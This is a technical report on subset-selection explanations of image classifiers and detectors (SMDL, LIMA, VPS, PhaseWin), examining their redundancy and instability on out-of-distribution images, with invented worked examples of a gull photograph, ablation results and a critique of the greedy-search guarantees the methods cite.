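# Subset-selection explanations of vision models on out-of-distribution images: redundancy, instability and uncertainty-guided remedies

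## What is a subset-selection explanation, and when is an image out of distribution?

A subset-selection explanation accounts for an image classifier's output with a short, ordered list of the image regions that do most to reproduce that output when a filler, usually black, covers everything else. It is a form of attribution, a family of techniques that rate how important each part of an input is to a model's output. Engineers use attribution to debug models, and it can help trace why a model got a particular image wrong. *Less is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recast attribution for images as a search over sets of regions, in a method known as SMDL. A later paper whose title also begins *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) developed SMDL into a faster method called LIMA.

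In *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025) reported that the regions selected by such explanations become redundant and unstable on images unlike those the model was trained on. They proposed guiding the search with an estimate of the model's uncertainty. Evaluating these claims requires some definitions, which a bird classifier can illustrate.

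### Class probabilities, heat maps and ordered regions

Take a neural network trained on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species that appears in all three papers. For a photograph $x$ the network computes a score $z_c$ for every species $c$, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c(x)=\frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{200}e^{z_j(x)}}$$

These 200 numbers add up to 1 whatever the photograph shows. The network has no output for "none of these", so it divides the same total among bird species even when the picture shows a sweet pepper, and one species may get a much higher number than the rest. *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* (2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier, which may confidently mislabel an aeroplane that happens to contain features separating cats from dogs.

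Suppose the photograph shows a gull above the sea, and the network gives "herring gull" a probability of 0.92. An attribution for this output must identify which parts of the photograph that probability depends on.

Most attribution methods answer with a heat map, which is one importance value per pixel. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, build theirs by hiding random parts of the image many times over and recording the target probability $f$ each time. With $M$ a random mask and $M(\lambda)=1$ meaning that pixel $\lambda$ stays visible, the importance of the pixel is

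$$S(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\right]$$

It is the average target probability over all the masks that leave this pixel in view. Averaging over every combination of surroundings loses information about which pixels the network needs together. For example, if the gull's two wings carry the same pattern, both come out equally warm, and the map does not show whether the network needs both wings or either one is enough.

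A subset-selection explanation works with whole regions, and it values each region in the company of those already chosen. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, define it formally. Cut the image into regions $v_1,\dots,v_n$ and let an objective $\mathcal{F}$ assign a score to any set of them. Write $S_r^{\pi}$ for the first $r$ regions of an ordering $\pi$. The ordering to look for is the one that maximises

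$$\sum_{r=1}^{n}\mathcal{F}(S_r^{\pi})$$

An ordering does well on this sum if it reaches a high score early. Trying every ordering is infeasible, because 49 regions, LIMA's usual number, can be ordered in about $6\times10^{62}$ ways. The methods therefore add one region at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the objective most. Their objectives combine several scores, but for the definitions we can treat $\mathcal{F}$ as the target probability on a masked image, which is the photograph with the chosen regions kept and the rest filled in.

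### Insertion and deletion

Petsiuk and colleagues also introduced the two measures that nearly all the evidence in this field relies on. Insertion starts from an empty canvas, reveals the regions in order of importance and records the target probability after each step. Deletion starts from the full photograph and removes regions in the same order. The area under each probability curve (AUC) is in effect an average probability. A good explanation has a high insertion AUC, because the first few regions are enough to restore the target probability, and a low deletion AUC, because removing those regions sharply lowers it.

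With $n$ regions of equal size, and $p_i$ the probability after $i$ steps, the trapezoid rule that LIMA uses reduces to

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{p_0+p_n}{2}+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}p_i\right)$$

The gull photograph is divided into four equal regions: the head, the body, the water and the sky. Explanation A lists them in the order water, head, body, sky, and explanation B in the order head, body, water, sky. The probabilities below are invented.

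| Regions revealed or removed | A, insertion | A, deletion | B, insertion | B, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| **AUC** | **0.68** | **0.25** | **0.48** | **0.47** |

For A, the insertion score is (0.48 + 0.56 + 0.80 + 0.88) / 4 = 0.68, where 0.48 is the mean of the two end points. The deletion score is (0.48 + 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.25. A does better than B on both measures. This is expected, because a search for the best ordering optimises roughly what the measures evaluate. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) makes this point about the whole family of methods.

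Insertion and deletion scores also depend on what fills the hidden regions. LIMA sets these regions to zero for both measures, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for insertion and a constant colour for deletion, so AUC values from different papers are often not comparable. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that the size of the removed pieces and the choice between the predicted and the true class also affect such tests.

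The user has to decide where to cut the ordered list of regions. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) stop once the chosen regions alone give the predicted class a probability of 0.7, which takes two regions in explanation A. An older rule by Shitole and colleagues requires 90 per cent of the response to the full image, here 0.83, which takes three regions. The length of the explanation therefore depends on the chosen threshold, even when the search and the photograph are the same.

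LIMA can also turn the list back into a heat map. It gives the first region a base value, and each later region its predecessor's value minus the size of the change that the later region caused. If the base is 1 and we use the target probability in place of LIMA's own scores, explanation A becomes 1.00 for the water, 0.76 for the head, 0.68 for the body and 0.64 for the sky. The map preserves the ranking, but the gaps do not measure importance in the way a reader of heat maps would expect. The head sits further below its predecessor than the sky does because the head added far more to the probability.

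### Cutting up the photograph

A photograph must be divided into regions before the search begins, and the division determines which explanations the search can find. SMDL starts from a square grid of $N \times N$ patches and a heat map produced by another attribution method. It ranks the patches by heat and assigns them in that order to $m$ regions, with $N^2/m$ patches in each. On a 10 × 10 grid with 25 regions, the four hottest patches form the first region, the next four form the second, and so on. The patches in a region need not touch, so a piece of beak may share a region with a piece of wave. In the experiments most relevant here, the heat map comes from HSIC-Attribution, a method from *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) based on a statistical measure of dependence between masked regions and the model's output.

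Superpixels are the main alternative. A superpixel is a connected patch of similar pixels, so its edges tend to follow those of objects. SLICO clusters similar pixels, while SEEDS starts with a rough partition and adjusts the borders until they follow object boundaries. LIMA recommends superpixels and drops the prior heat map. It can also take its regions from Segment Anything, a general segmentation model, but those regions are sometimes too large and mix useful evidence with harmful evidence.

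How an image is divided into regions affects the insertion AUC. On CUB photographs, SMDL scored 0.7262 with 25 regions grouped by the HSIC heat map, compared with 0.6903 with 49 single patches and 0.5805 with 196. Chen, Zhang and colleagues credit the prior heat map, but their comparison also changes the number of regions, so it cannot separate the two causes. Gupta and colleagues ran SMDL on CUB with all three partitions and got 0.6832 with the heat-map grid, 0.6656 with SEEDS and 0.7251 with SLICO. This spread of about 0.06 comes from the partition alone, and it is larger than the 0.01 or 0.02 that can separate two search methods.

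### When a faithful explanation looks wrong

The invented network depends more on the water than on the gull's head or body. The probability is 0.32 when the network is given the gull alone and 0.60 when it is given the water and sky without the gull. An ornithologist would still find explanation A absurd, because the water is not part of the bird, and would find B, which lists the head and body first, much more sensible.

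Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A is more faithful and B is more plausible. They regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, because it leads people to trust the model without good reason. Someone who saw B would expect the network to recognise a gull on a rubbish tip, whereas someone who saw A would check whether it could.

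Human judgement therefore cannot measure faithfulness. People who need an explanation do not already understand what the model does, so they can only report whether the explanation matches their own idea of a gull. Boxes and outlines drawn by annotators have the same problem. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. A score based on the box around the car penalises an explanation for including the road, even where the road led the classifier to "car". *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that annotations record where an object is, and no annotation exists for the evidence inside a model.

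An explanation that looks better to a person can be less faithful to the network. The LIMA paper compared two explanations of a network's output "clownfish". The rival heat map outlined the fish more neatly, but revealing the regions it marked did not raise the network's response. LIMA's selection also included some of the surroundings, and with those the network recognised the fish. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) measured a similar contrast over 200 test images. Grad-CAM, a heat-map method based on gradients, marked the whole hand and a little beyond, while its successor Grad-CAM++ drew tight maps around the fingers. The tight maps were less faithful. Keeping only the area they marked cut the network's confidence by 97 per cent on average, because the network had been using the context around the fingers.

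Gupta and colleagues illustrate the failure of existing methods on unfamiliar images with a map that picks out fragments and irrelevant background in an image of a bird from another dataset. The map is implausible, but it is unfaithful only if the network wasn't using those regions, and on an unfamiliar bird it may well have been using the background. Their insertion and deletion scores are better evidence because they are at least computed by querying the model.

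Insertion and deletion are still proxies, because nobody can observe a network's reasons directly. Different proxies can disagree, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out for language models. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which kinds of input, instead of whether it is faithful outright. A method could then be faithful enough on the birds it was developed with and much less so on others, which is the possibility this report examines.

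### Stability and redundancy

Stability is how little the selected regions change when the image, the model's weights or the search settings change slightly. Jiao and colleagues use a strict version for flips and rotations. If $t$ mirrors the photograph $x$ and $A$ produces the explanation, then $A(t(x))$ should equal $t(A(x))$. This means that when the photograph of the gull is mirrored, the selected regions should move to the mirrored positions and otherwise stay the same. Many attribution methods fail much easier tests. Earlier work that Jiao and colleagues review found that changes invisible to the eye can completely change a heat map without changing the predicted class.

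However, an explanation may be unstable either because the search jumped between two nearly equal regions, which is a fault of the method, or because the network itself switched from relying on the head to relying on the water when the photograph was flipped. In the second case, a faithful explanation has to change too. Stability alone is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, since a method that always selected the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable without explaining the network's prediction.

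Redundancy means selecting regions that add little to what the selected ones already supply. Suppose a finer partition cuts the water in two, and either half alone gives "herring gull" a probability of 0.50 while both together give 0.56. Whichever half is selected second adds only 0.06, so a compact explanation would skip it and select the head instead. But *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* requires a faithful explanation to identify every region that substantially influences the output. By that standard the second half arguably belongs in the explanation, since it would also give 0.50 on its own if the first were missing. Brevity and completeness conflict whenever an image contains the same evidence twice, and subset selection favors brevity.

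### Familiar and unfamiliar images

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training images, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti and colleagues, 2023) writes the OOD condition as $p_{\text{train}}(x)\neq p_{\text{ood}}(x)$. This definition is exact but very broad, since a slightly blurred gull and a sweet pepper both satisfy it. *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* (Farquhar and Gal, 2022) argues that this breadth is harmful because researchers may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have made progress on only one type. It distinguishes four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic. Gupta and colleagues adopted the first three.

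A transformed shift applies a specific operation to ID images. For the bird classifier, Gupta and colleagues added noise and geometric distortions to the CUB photographs. The gull is still a herring gull, and the clean original is available, so one can compare the two images' explanations to see whether the distortion changed them.

In a related shift, the images resemble the training data in content but come from another source. The example here is NABirds, a collection of North American birds with 555 categories. The classifier has only 200 outputs, so it has no correct label for many of these birds, and this related shift therefore includes some unseen classes.

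In complementary shift, the inputs come from classes or kinds that the training data left out. Gupta and colleagues used 50 non-animal categories, including sweet peppers, from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures of everyday things. Any species the network predicts for these images is wrong, so plausibility no longer applies, since nobody can point to the part of a pepper that makes it a gull. An explanation can still be faithful or unfaithful, because something in the picture did push the network towards that species, and the explanation can be right or wrong about what it was.

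The labels describe a pair of datasets rather than a single one. In a second experiment, on object detection, the training dataset is COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and all of CIFAR-100 counts as related. The boundary can also be blurry, since iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal species, serves as the complement of COCO even though COCO has a category for birds.

A photograph with three quarters of its area blacked out is unlike anything in CUB, so a search over regions queries the network on out-of-distribution inputs even when the original photograph is in distribution. If the photograph shows a pepper or a distorted gull, its masked versions differ from the training data because of both the masking and the original image.

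Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of a model's parameters. Many settings of the weights would fit the training photographs about equally well, but they may produce similar outputs for a typical gull and different outputs for a pepper. Gupta and colleagues imitate this variation by adding random noise to the weights of a single trained network, then measuring the sensitivity of its output layer by layer.

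## How do these methods choose image regions?

SMDL, the method that Gupta and colleagues set out to improve, already included an uncertainty estimate as one of the four scores it adds together to evaluate a set of regions. The later methods in the family keep some of these scores, drop others and search with less computation.

### From photograph to masked images

SMDL starts from a target class and the photograph's $m$ heat-ranked regions, where $m$ is 25 for the CUB birds and 98 for faces. Chen and colleagues store each region as a full-sized picture in which every pixel outside the region is zero, so regions can be combined by adding their pictures. Adding the gull's head to its body gives one picture with both on a black background, and adding all $m$ pictures gives back the photograph.

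The search starts with an empty set $S$. At each step, it tries every region not yet in $S$ and builds two masked images for each. One shows the candidate together with the regions already chosen, and the other shows everything else. Neural networks process both images, and the objective turns their outputs into one number. The candidate with the highest number is permanently added to $S$. In the experiments, the search continues until no region is left, because the insertion and deletion measures require a complete ordering.

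With $m$ regions, the search scores $m$ sets in the first step, $m-1$ in the second, and so on, for a total of $m(m+1)/2$. That is 325 sets for 25 regions and 4,851 for 98.

The target can be a class other than the one the network predicted. For 400 CUB photographs that the network had misclassified, Chen and colleagues set the target to the correct species and recorded its highest probability along the ordering. This averaged 0.45 for SMDL and 0.25 for the HSIC heat map that supplied its regions. They interpret the regions still hidden at the peak as the cause of the mistake. That is reasonable when hiding those regions corrects the prediction, but a search over hundreds of masked images will also find some that happen to give the target a high probability.

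### The four scores

Let $x_S$ be the masked image that shows only the regions in $S$. Let $F(x)$ be the feature vector of an image $x$, which is a list of numbers that a trained network computes before its final classification layer.

**Confidence** comes from an evidential network, which outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of the $K$ classes instead of a single list of probabilities. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible lists of probabilities. It is spread out when there is little evidence and narrow when there is a lot. The score is

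$$s_{\text{conf}}(S)=1-\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k(x_S)+1)}$$

The uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the sum of the total evidence and the number of classes, and the confidence is one minus the uncertainty. For 200 bird species, a total evidence of 200 gives an uncertainty of 200/400 and a confidence of 0.5, while a total of 1,800 gives a confidence of 0.9. Training minimises $\log\sum_k(e_k+1)-\log(e_y+1)$, where $e_k$ is the evidence for class $k$ and $y$ is the correct class. This is the negative logarithm of the average probability that the distribution assigns to the correct class.

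Chen and colleagues included this score in SMDL to guard against unfamiliar inputs by keeping the selected regions close to the training distribution. It has two weaknesses. First, it depends only on the total evidence across all classes, so strong evidence for a pelican raises the score even if the target is a herring gull. Second, the evidence comes from a separately trained network, whose uncertainty about a masked image may be low when that of the network being explained is high.

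**Effectiveness** rewards variety. It takes each selected region by itself, finds the selected region most similar to it and adds up the distances:

$$s_{\text{eff}}(S)=\sum_{s_i\in S}\ \min_{s_j\in S,\ j\neq i}\operatorname{dist}\big(F(s_i),F(s_j)\big)$$

The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, so it is near zero when the network represents two regions similarly. The formula is undefined for a single region, which has no neighbour, so an implementation must supply a value for that case.

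**Consistency** rewards a set that points towards the target on its own:

$$s_{\text{cons}}(S)=\frac{F(x_S)\cdot f}{\lVert F(x_S)\rVert\,\lVert f\rVert}$$

For bird images, $f$ is the weight vector for the target species in the classifier's last layer. For face images, it is the feature vector of the original photograph.

**Collaboration** rewards a set whose removal hurts. It is one minus the consistency of the regions left over. If $V$ is the set of all regions,

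$$s_{\text{colla}}(S)=1-s_{\text{cons}}(V\setminus S)$$

Consistency therefore corresponds roughly to insertion and collaboration to deletion. They are also the only two scores that depend on the target. SMDL's objective is the plain sum of all four:

$$\mathcal{F}(S)=s_{\text{conf}}(S)+s_{\text{eff}}(S)+s_{\text{cons}}(S)+s_{\text{colla}}(S)$$

The feature network runs twice and the evidential network once for each candidate set. With 25 regions, this takes about 1,000 network runs per photograph.

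### A greedy run by hand

The partition might divide the gull photograph into four regions: the left half of the water, the right half of the water, the head and the body. The two halves of the water are near-duplicates, with a feature distance of 0.05, while the head and body are 0.30 apart. The left water is 0.60 from the head and 0.50 from the body, and the right water is 0.62 from the head and 0.52 from the body. All these numbers are invented. Effectiveness counts as zero for a single region.

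| Step | Candidate set | Confidence | Effectiveness | Consistency | Collaboration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **left water** | 0.40 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.25 | **1.21** |
| 1 | right water | 0.39 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 1.17 |
| 1 | head | 0.30 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| 1 | body | 0.26 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| 2 | left water + right water | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
| 2 | **left water + head** | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.39 | **2.79** |
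| 2 | left water + body | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 2.38 |
| 3 | left water + head + right water | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 2.66 |
| 3 | **left water + head + body** | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 0.46 | **2.87** |
| 4 | **all four** | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.90 | **3.00** |

The search returns the order left water, head, body, right water. It needed ten sets to get there, and it never reconsidered a choice.

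In the second step, only the effectiveness score stops the search from adding the right half of the water, which duplicates the left half. Without that score, the right half would total 1.61 and the head 1.59, because the collaboration score favours the duplicate. Hiding one half of the water changes little, since the other half still supports "herring gull", but hiding both removes most of the evidence. A set with both halves therefore scores 0.58 on collaboration, against 0.39 for the left half with the head.

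Effectiveness also has a larger range than the other scores. It is a sum over regions, so the distance between two regions is counted twice when the set is a pair. Adding the head therefore raises effectiveness from 0 to 1.20, while every other score in the table changes by less than half as much. Effectiveness can also fall as the set grows, here from 1.20 to 1.10 and then to 0.70, which affects whether the approximation guarantee usually cited for greedy search applies.

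The first choice was also close, since the left water region scored only 0.04 higher than the right one. A slightly different photograph could have reversed their order.

### What each score is worth on the bird photographs

Chen and colleagues tested the scores by removing or reweighting them on 600 correctly classified CUB photographs, with regions from the HSIC heat map.

| Objective | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | Deletion AUC (lower is better) |
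|---|---|---|
| All four scores | 0.7262 | 0.0613 |
| Without confidence | 0.7169 | 0.0632 |
| Without effectiveness | 0.7227 | 0.0623 |
| Without consistency | 0.6753 | 0.0651 |
| Without collaboration | 0.7090 | 0.0811 |
| Consistency and collaboration only | 0.7181 | 0.0641 |
| Confidence only | 0.3455 | 0.3850 |
| All four, confidence weighted 20 times | 0.5979 | 0.1333 |

Using only the two scores that depend on the target, consistency and collaboration, gives an insertion AUC of 0.7181, which is 99 per cent of the full objective's result. As one would expect from their formulas, removing consistency worsens insertion the most, and removing collaboration worsens deletion the most.

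Adding confidence to the other three scores raises insertion AUC by 0.009, a small gain, and the comparison has no error bars. A search guided by confidence alone scores 0.3455, about half of what the HSIC heat map scores without any search (0.6843). An objective that weights confidence 20 times also scores below the heat map, probably because the confidence score ignores the target, so a heavy weight favours regions where the evidential network is certain, whatever it predicts. Weighting consistency 20 times gives an insertion AUC of 0.7276, which is above the heat map's score.

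On Celeb-A, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, removing the effectiveness score lowers insertion from 0.5752 to 0.2616, compared with a drop of 0.0035 on the birds. Removing the confidence score lowers insertion on Celeb-A by only 0.0017, and confidence adds little on the birds either. How much a score contributes thus depends heavily on the dataset and the model.

These results matter for the remedy proposed by Gupta and colleagues, who replaced this confidence score with one computed from layer-wise gradients. On familiar birds, the original score helped little and could do considerable harm if weighted too heavily. The ablation did not test whether it helps on unfamiliar images.

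### LIMA searches from both ends

With superpixels in place of heat-ranked patches, LIMA no longer depends on the quality of another method's heat map. It also drops the evidential network. Its confidence score uses the output probabilities $p_k$ of the network under explanation:

$$s_{\text{conf}}(S)=1+\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x_S)\log p_k(x_S)$$

This score is one minus the normalised entropy of the class probabilities. It equals 1 when one class has all the probability and 0 when all classes are equally likely. The score now describes the right network, but it still doesn't depend on the target, and the softmax can make it high even for an image of a pepper.

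The weights changed even more. Chen and colleagues multiply consistency by 20, collaboration by 5, confidence by 0.05 and effectiveness by 0.01. Raising confidence from 0 to 1 now changes the objective only as much as raising consistency by 0.0025, so in practice confidence can only decide between regions that otherwise score almost the same. Their ablation used ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and ImageBind, a model that relates images to text and sound. Removing confidence lowered the insertion score from 0.7463 to 0.7436.

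The paper's own figures for the consistency score contradict its conclusion that removing any of the four scores worsens both insertion and deletion. Without the consistency score, insertion drops to 0.5595, but deletion improves from 0.1280 to 0.1115. The two measures conflict, and the weights on the scores determine which one the search favours.

With LIMA's weights, the invented gull scores give the order left water, head, right water, body. The right water, the duplicate, moves from last to third because effectiveness has almost no weight and completing the water raises the collaboration score.

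LIMA's other change is a search that fills the ordering from both ends:

1. Score every remaining region as an addition to the front of the list, and move the best one there.
2. Take the $n_p$ remaining regions with the lowest scores as candidates for the back of the list.
3. Of these, move to the back the one that gives the lowest objective together with the regions already there.
4. Repeat until the two ends meet.

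Each round settles two regions instead of one. For 49 regions and $n_p=8$, Chen and colleagues' formula gives about 768 evaluations, against 1,225 for ordinary greedy search. That is 63 per cent as many, which agrees well with the drop in their time per image from 32 to 20 seconds.

The saving worsened both scores. Insertion fell from 0.8099 with ordinary greedy search to 0.7463, and deletion rose from 0.1260 to 0.1280. With $n_p=1$, the search took 16 seconds and insertion dropped to 0.6445. With $n_p=16$, it took 25 seconds and insertion reached only 0.7542. The method's weakness is that a region can add little early on but much more once complementary regions have been selected. By then, the search may have moved it to the back of the list, from which it cannot return.

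On CUB, LIMA with SLICO superpixels scored 0.7748 on insertion and 0.0560 on deletion, better than SMDL on both. But the two methods differ in their partition, number of regions, weights, confidence score and search, so we cannot tell from this comparison which change helped. The change in search is unlikely to be the reason, because it lowered insertion in the one test that isolated it.

### VPS explains a detected object

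An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position and a score for every class, so there is no single target probability to restore. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, adapted the search to this case in a method called VPS. The user specifies a target box $b^*$ and a class $c$. The clue score looks for the best match among all the boxes $b_i$ that the detector returns for the masked image, where $s_{c,i}$ is the score of box $i$ for class $c$:

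$$s_{\text{clue}}(S)=\max_i\ \operatorname{IoU}(b^*,b_i)\cdot s_{c,i}$$

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A box with an IoU of 0.9 and a class score of 0.3 contributes 0.27, and one with an IoU of 0.5 and a class score of 0.6 contributes 0.30. The second box would therefore set the clue score, even though its position is much worse.

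The maximum includes boxes that the detector would normally discard for their low scores. This matters early in the search, when hardly any of the image is visible and no box would pass the usual threshold. Without these boxes, many candidates would tie at zero and the search could not rank them.

The collaboration score applies the same formula to the regions left over, and the objective is the sum of the two:

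$$s_{\text{colla}}(S)=1-s_{\text{clue}}(V\setminus S),\qquad \mathcal{F}(S)=s_{\text{clue}}(S)+s_{\text{colla}}(S)$$

With the confidence and effectiveness scores removed, Chen and colleagues tested the remaining two, clue and collaboration, on COCO photographs with Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description. The clue score alone gave an insertion AUC of 0.5370 and a deletion AUC of 0.0799. Collaboration alone gave 0.3632 and 0.0378, and both together gave 0.5459 and 0.0375. The clue score therefore accounts for nearly all of the insertion result and collaboration for nearly all of the deletion result, as with the bird images. The best competing method, D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors, had an insertion AUC of 0.4412 and a deletion AUC of 0.0402.

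The formulas need a detector that outputs a score for each box. Florence-2, a vision-language model that writes box coordinates as text, doesn't output scores, so for this model the search has to rely on IoU alone.

An objective with only these two parts does nothing to prevent duplicates. If we sum only the consistency and collaboration scores for the gull, with equal weights, the order becomes left water, right water, head, body. The second half of the water has now ranked fourth, third and second for the same photograph and the same invented scores, depending only on how the objective weights its parts. The objective can therefore produce redundant regions even when the network and the image are ordinary.

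### PhaseWin avoids scoring every region again

VPS still uses ordinary greedy search. With 100 regions, it scores 5,050 sets using two masked images each, so one object requires 10,100 detector runs. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the VPS objective but replaces the search. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to image classifiers and captioning models.

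At the start of each phase, PhaseWin scores every remaining region once and accepts the best one, called the anchor. It then compares the other regions with the anchor's gain, the amount by which the anchor raised the objective. Suppose that gain is 0.40, and the thresholds (invented here) are 50 per cent of it for keeping a region and 5 per cent for deleting one. Regions with a gain of at least 0.20 form a pool of strong candidates, those with a gain of 0.02 or less are deleted, and the rest wait for the next phase.

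The algorithm then sorts the pool by the gains it has already measured and places the top candidates in a window, which holds 16 regions when the image has 50. It recomputes the gain of only one or a few regions in the window and accepts or postpones each. If a recomputed gain falls below a set fraction of the yardstick, the phase ends early and a new full scan begins.

The gains must be recomputed because the stored values were calculated before the anchor joined the set. In the gull photograph, the right water would enter the pool with a stored gain almost equal to the left water's, but choosing the left water has changed how much the right water can add, and the recomputed gain reflects this. The deletion rule uses only the stored gains, so it could discard a region that is useless by itself but valuable in combination with others. Gu and colleagues set the deletion threshold so low that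 the rule rarely takes effect.

The table shows what this saves. One evaluation is one run of the model on one masked image.

| Model and data | Evaluations, greedy | Evaluations, PhaseWin | Insertion, greedy | Insertion, PhaseWin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, ImageNet | 1,736 | 872 | 0.8239 | 0.7990 |
| CLIP ResNet-101, ImageNet | 1,737 | 951 | 0.6525 | 0.5981 |
| Grounding DINO, COCO, 50 regions | 2,549 | 537 | 0.5195 | 0.4785 |
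| Grounding DINO, COCO, 100 regions | 10,100 | 2,853 | 0.5459 | 0.5141 |
| Florence-2, COCO, 50 regions | 2,548 | 2,184 | 0.7678 | 0.7615 |

CLIP is a model that matches images with text, tested here with two image networks. With the larger one, ViT-L/14, PhaseWin halves the computation and keeps 97 per cent of the insertion score, though the deletion score worsens from 0.1388 to 0.1625. That seems a better trade-off than LIMA's search from both ends, which lost 8 per cent of the insertion score and saved a little over a third of the time, but the two tests used different models.

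According to the first PhaseWin paper, the method achieves over 95 per cent of greedy search's faithfulness with about 20 per cent of the computation. On COCO with 50 regions, it reaches 92 per cent of greedy search's insertion score with 21 per cent of the computation. On RefCOCO, where the detector has to find the object that a phrase describes, it reaches 96 per cent with 28 per cent. Florence-2 hardly benefits. Gu and colleagues attribute this to regions reinforcing one another in that model, so that the gain from adding a region tends to grow as the set grows, whereas PhaseWin relies on gains that shrink.

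On COCO, going from 50 to 100 regions multiplies PhaseWin's evaluations by 5.3 and greedy search's by 4, although PhaseWin's evaluations are claimed to grow almost in proportion to the number of regions. This is not a clean test of the claim, because the theoretical result assumes a fixed window, while the 100-region setting doubles the window and also uses a stricter stopping rule. Still, with these settings, PhaseWin's relative advantage over greedy search shrank as the partition became finer.

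The shortcut also lowers the insertion score more when the network responds weakly to the target. Gu and colleagues found that, averaged over three classifiers, PhaseWin kept 95 per cent of greedy search's insertion score on correctly classified photographs. On misclassified photographs, it kept 93 per cent when the target was the class the network wrongly predicted, and 87 per cent when the target was the correct class.

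## Does greedy search come with a guarantee?

Greedy search never reverses a choice, so it can miss the best set of regions. For one class of objectives, a classical theorem limits how far the greedy score can fall below the best possible score. Chen and colleagues cite this theorem for SMDL, and Gupta and colleagues for their uncertainty-guided version, but the objectives in both papers fall outside that class.

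### What the theorem promises

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved the theorem in 1978. The objective $F$ must be nonnegative and monotone, which means that adding a region never lowers it. It must also be submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns: if $A$ is contained in $B$ and the region $a$ is in neither, then

$$F(A\cup\{a\})-F(A)\ \ge\ F(B\cup\{a\})-F(B)$$

Let $S_k$ be the first $k$ regions that greedy search picks and $S_k^*$ the best possible set of $k$ regions. Under these conditions,

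$$F(S_k)\ \ge\ \left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k\right)F(S_k^*)\ \ge\ \left(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\right)F(S_k^*)$$

The factor is 0.75 for two regions and 0.64 for 25, and it approaches 0.63 as the number of regions $k$ grows. For every $k$, greedy search achieves exactly this factor on some objectives.

The proof uses each condition once. Suppose the search has reached a set $S$. By monotonicity, $S$ and $S_k^*$ together score at least as much as $S_k^*$ alone. By submodularity, adding all $k$ regions of $S_k^*$ to $S$ gains no more than the sum of what each would add to $S$ by itself. At least one of these regions therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the gap between $F(S)$ and $F(S_k^*)$, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $k$ steps, less than $1/e$ of the original gap is left, and the original gap was at most $F(S_k^*)$ because $F$ is nonnegative.

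The bound would cover the whole ordering, because it holds for every $k$ and a greedy list of five regions begins with the greedy list of four. However, it is loose. In the gull example from the previous section, the left water and the head score 2.79 together. If that is the best pair, any pair scoring above 2.09 satisfies the theorem, including the left water and the body at 2.38. The bound also applies to the search objective, which combines several scores, and does not directly bound the target probability.

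### The proof for SMDL

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues argue that the sum of SMDL's four scores is monotone and submodular, provided that each added region contributes to the interpretation. This condition assumes much of the monotonicity they are trying to prove. The search eventually adds every region, including those that lower the target score.

Gupta and colleagues state that both of their objectives have the two properties, but they give no proof. They could not have used SMDL's proof, because they replaced its confidence score. Their new score also depends on the other images in the batch, so the same set of regions can receive different values in different batches.

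For the confidence, consistency and collaboration scores, Chen and colleagues assume that a region is small enough for a first-order Taylor approximation. This approximation gives the effect of adding the region as a gradient multiplied by its pixels. They treat this effect as close to zero, conclude that the region adds about as much to the small set as to the large one, and count the inequality as satisfied.

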